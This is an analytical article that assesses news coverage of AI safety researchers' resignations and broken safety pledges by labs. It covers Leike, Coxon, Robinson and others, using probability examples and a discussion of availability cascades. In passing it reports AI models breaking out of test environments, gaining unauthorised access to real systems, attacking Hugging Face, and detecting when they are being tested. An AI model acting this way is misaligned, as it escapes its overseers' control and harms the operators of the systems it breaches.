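# Criticisms of News Coverage of AI Safety Resignations and Broken Lab Promises

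## What the press reported and what its critics object to

Since 2023, several researchers have left the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and publicly warned that the technology is dangerous or that their employer is careless with it. Over the same period, some of those companies broke safety commitments. News outlets reported both, and some critics think reporters believed the warnings too easily, while others think they believed the companies too easily.

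Most of the cases involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021. Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also come up. A *safety departure* is an exit from such a company that the person leaving, or the press, links to concern about AI safety. Reporters have sometimes counted people who gave no such reason. Many of those who left explained why in a *resignation post*, a public message, usually on the social platform X.

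### The departures

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field of AI and who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told The New York Times he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company within days of each other. They had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that in their farewells Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI's future systems would be safe, while Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to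 shiny products."

Steven Adler, a safety lead at OpenAI, disclosed in January 2025 that he had left in late 2024. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities) "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab yet knew how to keep such systems working towards human goals.

Several people left AI companies within a few days in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising and said so in a New York Times essay. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Two co-founders of xAI left within 24 hours of each other. CNN reported these departures together as a "wave".

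On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked only briefly after a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The post spread much further than any earlier one. It followed a tense summer in which each company had announced that its models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

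David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported Robinson's argument that AI companies should copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. It also included OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security and improving its monitoring of models.

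### Lab promises, and why they turn up in the same stories

A *lab promise* is an AI company's public commitment about safety, such as a pledge to reserve a share of computing power for safety research, to run a test before releasing a model, or to pause under a certain condition. When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

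Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its computing power or how long its testers had with a model. Employees can, but they have good reasons to keep quiet while they hold the job, so the first person able and willing to say a promise was broken is often someone who has just left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, became a regular source this way. In August 2024 he told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on those risks. Fortune (2024) noted that he could not speak to the reasons behind all the resignations and only suspected that they matched his own. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the article did not include the company's explanation for the departures.

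The two subjects have also appeared in the news at the same time. On the day Leike posted his criticism, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. In February 2026, CNN covered Hitzig's resignation together with a report by the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

A resignation does not always involve a broken promise, though. Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson's complaint was about culture more than any particular rule. When an article conflates resignations with broken promises, readers may take a resignation as proof of a breach that the person leaving never alleged.

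### Five charges against the coverage

Critics make five complaints about this reporting:

- Overweighting: reporters gave departures and resignation posts more prominence, or drew stronger conclusions from them, than their value as evidence supports.
- Face-value sourcing: reporters repeated former employees' accounts without checking their knowledge, interests and record, or looking for corroboration.
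- Merging: reporters put unlike worries, from advertising to human extinction, under the single heading of "safety".
- Favouring doom: reporters and editors preferred predictions of catastrophe to less dramatic accounts of AI.
- Dependence on companies: reporters leaned too heavily on companies' own statements and on the access that companies can grant or withhold.

AI researchers tend to make the charges of overweighting and merging. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described Coxon's exit as a "fairly innocuous event" that drew wide attention because the public was already uneasy and because "fear sells". He also complained that people use the phrase "existential risk" for very different things. Strictly, it means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Lambert thinks extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he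 takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously, and he fears that the public will now accept or dismiss both together. He is criticizing the whole public conversation, including the press. He also has a stake in the outcome, because he supports AI models that anyone can download and modify and expects governments to restrict them if alarm grows.

The charge that reporters took the warnings at face value comes mostly from commentators who see the warnings as a campaign for regulation. They include some accelerationists, who hold that AI should develop as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, objected that The Wall Street Journal did not mention how new Coxon was at Anthropic until the tenth paragraph of its story. Readers can check that complaint, but the same commentary also made the much larger claim that the whole episode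 was "an op" in Anthropic's interest. Lambert has doubts about the coverage but considers Coxon sincere.

Officials and media scholars have accused the press of favouring warnings of doom. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe.) Sacks was attacking the people behind the warnings, so his complaint applies to the press only if reporters passed the warnings on uncritically.

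In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the media scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that news outlets quote warnings of catastrophe but rarely mention the two movements behind many of them. Effective altruism tries to calculate how to do the most good, and parts of it fund work on existential risk. The leading figures of the overlapping "rationality" movement treat advanced AI as a threat to humanity. She asks reporters to state who is warning, which ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work, and says they need not denounce it.

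Weiss-Blatt also made a stronger complaint in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), which accused a documentary film of giving "disproportionate weight to baseless claims" by featuring an AI pioneer alongside someone who predicts human extinction. Balance is false only where the evidence clearly favours one side, so a reader has to settle the dispute about AI risk before accepting this charge. Her request for context does not depend on that dispute, because a reporter can name a source's funders however likely disaster is.

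Critics of the industry say that reporters depend on the companies they cover through *access journalism*, reporting that relies on interviews, early briefings or exclusives that the subject can withhold. Such briefings are routine. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical result and told them it had begun training a much more powerful model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Money is a related worry. The journalist Sipho Kings, writing for Nieman Lab, objected that large Western newsrooms were "signing secret deals" with AI companies. These facts show a motive and an opportunity to soften stories about resignations, but proving that any outlet did so would require actual cases.

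Critics who allege overweighting, face-value sourcing, merging or a taste for doom think the press trusted warnings too much, while those who allege dependence on companies think it trusted the companies too much. Reporters could make both mistakes, even in a single article that opens with a warning and closes with a denial without examining either.

The two directions also overlap, because some critics believe the alarm is good for business. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that many people read this as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. If the fear marketing reading were right, a reporter who repeated the warning uncritically would also be helping to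 promote the company. The article rejected both readings because influential figures in AI had given similar estimates for years.

### News value, evidential weight and accuracy

Arguments about the coverage often go wrong because critics, and sometimes the journalists who answer them, treat three questions as one: whether an event deserves readers' attention (*news value*), how much it should change anyone's confidence in a particular conclusion (*evidential weight*), and whether the article's statements are true (*accuracy*).

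An event supports a conclusion to the extent that the event would be more likely if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried researcher resigns in a given year with probability 0.6 if the company is reckless and 0.4 if it is careful. The resignation is then 1.5 times as likely if the company is reckless, so a reader who began at 50% should move to 60%, a small but real change. An AI company that recruits people because they worry about AI will lose some of them in public whether or not it behaves well. A resignation that comes with specific, checkable facts is stronger evidence, because a careful company would rarely produce such facts.

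The xAI departures of February 2026 show that a story can be newsworthy and accurate without being good evidence about safety. Two founders leaving within a day was certainly news, and CNN accurately told readers that the reasons were unclear. But an exit without a known reason is almost no evidence about safety, and CNN still included it in a story about people "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out". Tech Brew (2026) described the xAI founders' farewells as amicable-sounding and still concluded that the month's exits pointed to "a bigger ethical problem". The weak point in both articles is the inference drawn from the exits, which a line-by-line fact-check of the xAI material would not catch.

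Factual errors can also leave a conclusion unaffected. Nolan's report dated Coxon's post to Monday instead of Tuesday, but the argument doesn't depend on the day. A discrepancy over Hinton matters more. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven "catastrophe" at 10% to 20%, whereas Axios gives the same odds for human extinction. A catastrophe need not kill everyone, so these are different claims.

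A lack of novelty does not make a claim weak. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* called his message "not-at-all breaking news", and Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier warnings of the same kind since 2023, from more senior people. Both remarks concern news value, and the evidence is stronger for some of Coxon's claims than for others. His claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone is well supported, because Hubinger and another senior Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed it. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since they work in the same place and share many of the same assumptions. Coxon also said that neither company "is acting responsibly", but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

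Robinson's essay is stronger evidence on a narrower point, whether OpenAI's "sprints from one launch to the next" left enough time for care. He was well placed to judge this because he spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. Sharma referred to Anthropic only vaguely in his letter and did not explain why he was leaving, so readers can learn very little about the company from it, however accurately reporters quoted it.

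Each charge therefore has to be tested differently. Overweighting and face-value sourcing mainly concern how much weight the evidence deserves, and a newspaper can be guilty of either in an article with no false sentences. Merging is partly a matter of accuracy, since "safety" may be the wrong word for an objection to advertising. A preference for doom or for company statements can show up in one article, but the charge is about a pattern across many, so a critic who makes it has to count the stories that editors played down or never ran.

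## Whether resignation posts received too much weight

Critics who say that resignation posts received too much weight rely on three premises:

1. The prominence of a story tells readers how strong its evidence is.
2. One resignation is weak evidence about a company.
3. The most prominent posts owed their prominence to reach and timing, and not to their content.

Jacob Coxon's post of September 2026 is the main test, because no other resignation post came close to its audience.

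### Prominence and strength

Readers tend to treat a claim's prominence as a sign of its strength. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, trace this habit to the *availability heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they recall examples. Someone who can name four researchers who quit in alarm, and none who quit for a bigger salary, will probably overestimate how often alarm is the reason people leave, even if no editor intended that effect.

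Editors can counteract the effect by telling readers how uncertain the evidence is. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) included an editors' note that called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The editors published the story anyway because they thought members of Congress should know that AI's creators thought a catastrophe was possible. That is a fair reason to run a story prominently without vouching for its claims.

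But the same article overstated how new the warnings were. It called "unprecedented" an understatement for companies warning that their own products could destroy humanity. A second Axios article that day listed similar estimates from earlier years, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

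### Why Coxon's post travelled further

Lichtenberg compared the view counts of three resignation posts on X. Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put Coxon's total at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times Leike's.

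X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one account can produce several. Lichtenberg went too far when he wrote that "over 100 million accounts" showed the public now took the idea of an AI apocalypse seriously. Many of those views came from repeat visits, and people can see a post without agreeing with it. The figures also cover different periods. But correcting for these problems would not close a gap of 16 to 1, let alone 100 to 1.

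Seniority did not decide the audience, since Coxon's post reached more people than Leike's. Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, while Leike had co-led OpenAI's best-known safety team. Lichtenberg's comparison cannot show that content made no difference, however, because the posts were not "nearly identical," as he called them. Leike accused one company of putting products ahead of safety. Coxon made the much more frightening claim that people building AI at several companies believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

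Explanations based on timing also come in two kinds, which affect the charge differently. Lichtenberg stressed public anger about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Opinion had turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of respondents in one poll were worried about rising electricity prices. Electricity prices have no bearing on whether AI could escape human control, so any attention that came from this worry was unrelated to the strength of Coxon's evidence.

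Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gave more weight to developments in AI itself. He wrote that for years, warnings had circulated among people already interested in AI risk and then faded, but that in 2026 conditions changed. He pointed to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to an OpenAI mathematical result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In his account, a simple, frightening story then arrived, helped by some publicity arranged in advance, and spread further than Coxon or anyone else expected.

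If Lambert is right, some of the extra attention was reasonable, because a warning that companies may lose control of their models deserves a closer look after models have broken out of a test environment. The polls and view counts cannot show how much of the audience came for that reason rather than because of data centres or simple fear.

### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg also suggested a less flattering explanation, which he took from the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein. In an *availability cascade*, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and more people then repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein identify two motives for repeating the claim. Some people lack information of their own and reasonably infer from others' apparent beliefs that the claim is true. Others go along with it to win approval or avoid blame. The two groups reinforce each other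 because a listener cannot easily tell whether an endorsement is sincere.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. In 1978 local news stories and a residents' campaign spread the fear that the waste was making people ill. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the government moved hundreds of families. Later peer-reviewed studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. As the alarm grew, sceptics found fewer neighbours and press reports that shared their doubts, and some presumably stopped voicing them. Kuran and Sunstein call this loss of dissent an *unavailability cascade*.

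People often use the idea of availability cascades to dismiss a scare. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, and he opens with H. L. Mencken's line about politicians who frighten the public with mostly imaginary "hobgoblins". But the theory applies to true beliefs as well as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a cascade can do good by overcoming public apathy, and they mention second-hand smoke as a problem that people might be too embarrassed to raise alone. Lichtenberg concluded that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton, or to disbelieve him.

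The response to Coxon only partly fits the theory. As it predicts, politicians with little technical knowledge took up the warning within about two days. But the sceptics did not go quiet. Lambert published his doubts about extinction two days after the post, and Gizmodo and The Daily Wire ran hostile pieces.

### What one exit shows, and what five show

The second premise can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose a careful lab averages one alarmed public exit a year and a careless lab averages three. If exits happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* exits in a year is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the yearly average. The probability of at least one exit is then 1 − e^(−λ), or 63% for the careful lab and 95% for the careless one.

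At least one alarmed exit is therefore only 1.5 times as likely at the careless lab, the same small ratio as in the earlier example of the worried researcher. If a reader also knows that nobody else left in alarm that year, the evidence favors the careful lab, because the probability of exactly one exit is 37% there and 15% at the careless lab. A news story about a single resignation can mislead by not mentioning how many others there were.

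Five exits look like much stronger evidence of carelessness. The careful lab has at least five in 0.4% of years and the careless lab in 18%. That ratio of about 50 would raise a reader's probability that the lab is careless from 50% to 98%. The ratio is this large because, under these assumptions, each additional exit triples the odds that the lab is careless. The table shows how the result changes when the assumptions fail.

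| Alarmed public exits in a year | Careful lab | Careless lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 95% | 1.5 |
| At least five, all independent | 0.4% | 18% | about 50 |
| At least five, when outside events triple both labs' rates | 18% | 95% | about 5 |
| At least five, when every first exit prompts four more | 63% | 95% | 1.5 |
| At least five, when the careless lab keeps two leavers in three quiet | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 |

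Resignations at AI companies are probably not independent. Coxon ended his post by urging other lab researchers to think about what they were taking part in. Kuran and Sunstein note that well-publicised suicides can prompt others by making people think of the act and by reducing its stigma. Resigning in public is a far milder act, but publicity may encourage it in the same ways. In the extreme case, where the first resignation always sets off the rest, a reader learns no more from five resignations than from one.

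Quiet exits also distort the count. The Chinese commentary account 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It reported that a company may make departing staff sign a promise not to criticise it if they want to keep shares they have already earned. If a careless lab has three times as many worried leavers as a careful one but silences two of every three, outsiders see the same number of alarmed exits at both, so counting exits wouldn't reveal which lab is careless.

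However, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top AI researchers are so scarce that their employers let them criticise rivals and discuss the AI race freely on X. Resignations over safety concerns may therefore be more visible in AI than in industries where equally worried people keep silent.

Adding up exits across the whole industry can also make careful labs look careless. Lichtenberg counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at leading labs since 2023. At the hypothetical rate for careful labs, three labs would produce nine alarmed exits in three years. Five exits across the industry would therefore not suggest carelessness, unlike five from one lab in one year.

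### How many people leave anyway

People also leave AI companies in large numbers for ordinary reasons. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many people hired across the technology industry between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If the losses were spread evenly, OpenAI lost about 18% of these hires a year and Anthropic about 11%. That is between 100 and 200 departures a year for every 1,000 such employees, of which the press might report one or two as safety departures.

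*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported more recent figures from the data company Zeki, whose analysis covered 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two for every one who left. The ratios for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan gave reasons for its losses that were unrelated to safety: cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

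Anthropic's 22 to 1 ratio is poor evidence that its researchers are content, because any company that hires very fast will have a high ratio. Zeki put the growth of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at about 152% a year. At that rate, a lab is two and a half times as large after one year and should expect two and a half times as many alarmed exits, even if its conduct and the mood of its staff stay the same. A rising count of resignations therefore means little until it is divided by the number of employees.

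Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term risk staff had left by August 2024. This is more useful than a list of names because a share can be compared with other turnover. It looks high compared with the third of recent hires that OpenAI lost over two years, though how much higher depends on how quickly the risk staff left.

### From departures to a verdict on OpenAI

After Ilya Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the law professor Peter Salib argued in a Lawfare commentary, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), that their departures justified the conclusion in his title. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place for someone worried about AI to work, since it had the most advanced systems and huge resources. He thought people who sincerely had that worry would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

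Salib also considered whether the safety team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. He rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. He then considered whether opinion inside OpenAI had reasonably changed, but argued that a company could not responsibly disband such a team less than a year after creating it. He concluded that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or all those who had left were "delusional".

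The argument is weak where it moves from sincere worry to abandonment. A worried researcher might leave because another company offered better conditions for the same work. Fortune (2025), citing SignalFire's data, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. They moved for many reasons, but the pattern shows that many people who knew OpenAI well preferred a rival. A safety researcher could make the same move just because OpenAI was the worse of the two.

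The people Salib counted were also less united than his two possibilities require. He acknowledged that only Leike had left explicitly in protest, but he still counted Sutskever, who had said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe systems. He also counted the board members who lost their seats after trying to remove Altman in November 2023. Several of the people who left later had been at OpenAI during that crisis, so their departures were closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

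Two other facts in the essay are much better evidence than the number of exits that OpenAI had neglected a programme it had publicly called essential. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning computing power, which fits Fortune's later report on the unkept pledge. The broader claim, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, depends on its other safety work, which Salib did not examine. Leike's phrase, that safety had "taken a backseat", describes a change in priorities. Salib's text was more careful than his title, since he introduced his conclusion with "it would seem".

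### Support from people who stayed

Coxon's defenders have a good reply to the charge that the press built too much on one resignation, because people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's account of what AI developers believe and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human goals. Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed.

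These replies weaken the third premise, because they added content that earlier resignations lacked. Axios judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and the writer Cal Newport found the colleagues' responses more shocking than the resignation. The replies are also hard to explain as a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with good private information to resist the crowd, and Hubinger and Marks knew far more about Anthropic's research than the politicians who joined in.

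Lambert doubts that insiders' judgement deserves so much trust. He thinks many employees of the leading labs, especially Anthropic's, are "out of touch" and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, though he concedes that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did. Nolan cited evidence from outside the labs, a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Those answers came four years before Coxon's post, so its popularity cannot have influenced them. They show that the worry is widespread among researchers, but they cannot show that it is justified.

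Some reporters made the insiders' statements stronger than they were. Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Axios opened its report by saying all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was careful to explain that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake. But she also wrote that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, whereas Hubinger had written that it was "not clearly on track". Errors like these give the evidence too much weight, and readers can check them against the original posts.

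The other main reply is that many lab employees had gone public before Coxon did. On 28 July 2026 they published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. People kept signing, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. A wish to fit in is a poor explanation for the anonymous signatures, because those signers won no public approval.

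The 1,324 signers would be about 6% of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's analysis, though the two groups do not match exactly and many who agreed may not have signed. That is enough signers to show that Coxon was not an isolated case, but far too few to show that most researchers shared his view.

The signers also asked for less than Coxon did. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone could sign it and still think that both companies were behaving responsibly. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, six weeks before Coxon accused their companies of gambling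 with people's lives.

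## Whether former employees were believed too readily

The Anthropic employees who backed Jacob Coxon confirmed what many AI researchers believe about the risk. They did not vouch for his motives or for the way he went public, and critics say reporters asked too little about both. A reporter can guard against face-value sourcing with four checks:

- Position: what the person could have learned in their job.
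- Interests: what they gain or lose by speaking.
- Background: their record and affiliations.
- Corroboration: which other people or documents support the account.

Former employees make two kinds of statement, which reporters need to check differently. *Testimony* concerns what the speaker saw, heard or did, such as how much computing power a team received. The speaker's position matters most for testimony, because someone who wasn't present can only pass on what others said. A *forecast* concerns what will happen, such as whether AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade. No job lets someone observe the future, so a reporter has to ask about the person's reasoning and how accurate their earlier predictions were.

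Axios blurred observation and prediction at the end of its interview with Coxon. It described people who had seen AI's most advanced abilities up close and were "warning that what they saw could end humanity as we know it." They had seen models that worried them and predicted that the end of humanity could follow.

### What Coxon could know

Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had spent about two years and eight months at OpenAI, then four months at Anthropic. He was much better placed to judge OpenAI's habits than Anthropic's, yet his post condemned both in one sentence. In his work he would have seen how fast models were improving and heard how colleagues talked about the danger, but he would not normally have been present when executives decided whether to release a model.

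Some of what he said was easy to check. He told Axios that models detecting when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", and Anthropic had described the same behaviour a year earlier in its published safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Coxon's main complaint about Anthropic's conduct, that the pressure to race would make it cut corners, was a forecast. Axios still called him a "whistleblower" in its headline. The word usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, and it gives a source authority before readers learn what the source has seen. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee. One of its examples, Frances Haugen, left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. Coxon brought no documents and alleged no hidden misconduct,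 but he didn't describe a personal grievance to Axios either, so neither label suits him.

His forecast depends on *recursive self-improvement*, the idea that AI will do more and more of the work of building better AI. Lambert summarized the usual argument for it as follows. Progress is already fast and relies heavily on AI tools, some of which outperform people in fields such as mathematics, so AI will work on itself until it outperforms people in every relevant field. Lambert objected that this ignores human bottlenecks, such as how companies allocate resources, and that today's models remain weak at intuition and some kinds of reasoning. He expects real but diminishing gains, which he calls "lossy self-improvement".

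Lambert acknowledges that insiders have predicted AI's progress well, which is a reason to listen to their next prediction about its abilities. It is a weaker reason to accept a prediction of extinction, which also depends on very capable AI turning on people and nobody stopping it. Reporters who gave Coxon's predicted date without this reasoning left readers to judge it by his job title.

### What he gave up and what he kept

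Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. New employees have to stay six months before the shares are theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If his account of the shares is right, it rules out the simplest version of the "fear marketing" theory, that he was frightening people to make himself richer when Anthropic went public.

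The loss of his shares is better evidence that he was sincere than that his claims were accurate. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and received the shares too, though the summer's security incidents might have dropped out of the news by then. But anyone who leaves Anthropic after four months loses the same shares, whatever their reason.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, as Axios disclosed. It is hard to say whether they give him a reason to issue warnings or to avoid them. The shares could lose value if warnings like his lead to strict regulation, or gain value if the warnings advertise how powerful the technology is. A reporter can't settle that, but readers should know about the shares.

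### Earlier ties to effective altruism

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made the most detailed attack on Coxon's background. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he admitted that he too had taken the story "more or less at face value" until his son looked into it.

Goertzel then described two links Coxon had to effective altruism before he worked at an AI company. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates the funding of non-profits, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people interested in the long-term future. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna,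 whose fortune also supports the movement's largest funder. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher and had joined the labs to change them from inside.

The fellowship is weak evidence of what Coxon believed, since an institution's fellows may not share its donors' views. The scholarship is more relevant, but Goertzel learned the amount second-hand. He called the exact figure "online gossip" because records naming the recipients no longer seemed to be public.

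Goertzel had even less evidence of a plan. He pointed to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, which he says has long urged ambitious young people to take jobs at leading labs and change them from within. He gave no evidence that Coxon followed this advice, and a public resignation is nearly the opposite of working from within. Goertzel also mentioned that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with his theory, because the campaign he describes would have attacked a company in which the movement's main patron had invested. The Daily Wire theorised that the episode served Anthropic. Both Goertzel and the Daily Wire treated the resignation as staged, but they disagreed about whom it was meant to help.

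Goertzel's criticism of the coverage is stronger than his theory about a campaign. He wrote that seeing the labs through an effective altruist's eyes was "fine" but that neither Coxon nor the press had presented the story that way. In the opening lines that paddo quotes, Coxon introduced himself only by his research jobs. Axios wrote that his "breaking point" was the difficulty of monitoring new models combined with the pressure to win. Readers could easily have thought he was a technical researcher whose concerns came from the work itself.

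Reporters could have corrected that picture in a sentence or two, giving the kind of context Nirit Weiss-Blatt asks for. They could also have told readers what Coxon planned to do next. Stanciuc reported that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. According to Goertzel, Coxon told TIME that he admired the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, and hoped to do work "in that vein". Public attention helps someone who wants to make a living by warning the public, even if that work pays far less than a lab does.

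### The exclusive and the publicity firm

Coxon's announcement was less spontaneous than it looked on X. Lambert wrote that Coxon had arranged an *exclusive*, a story given to one outlet first, with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. An exclusive gives reporters time to call former colleagues and check a CV, but it also gives the newspaper a reason to want the story to be important.

Lambert guessed that Coxon also told AI safety advocacy groups about his plan, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the post. He noted that Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day and conceded that the whole thing looked like "a very well-executed, coordinated media campaign".

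Even so, he called it "opportunistic" and denied that it was a conspiracy, mainly because nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. That is a poor reason, since people can plan a campaign and still be surprised by its success. He argued more convincingly that asking allies to share a post is normal practice. He also relied on established AI researchers who knew Coxon and his intentions and vouched for his good faith.

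On 24 September 2026, Pirate Wires, an outlet that covers technology and politics, reported that the public relations firm DEY. had worked for Coxon. Coxon had earlier told Fox News that he had worked with no third parties. The report suited people who, like David Sacks, already believed that an organised "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind public fear of AI.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it had help with publicity, and someone whose post has drawn more than 100 million views has good reason to hire people to deal with the press. Falsely denying that help would be more serious, because readers have only Coxon's word for some of his story, including why he left. His answer could have been true when he gave it if the firm started working for him after the Fox interview, but it was misleading at best if the firm helped to arrange the Journal exclusive.

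Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, described the suspicions that followed Coxon's post as "conspiracy theories". That description fits the claim that Anthropic staged the resignation, but not the exclusive, which is a fact about how the story came out. The table separates the claims by how well they are supported.

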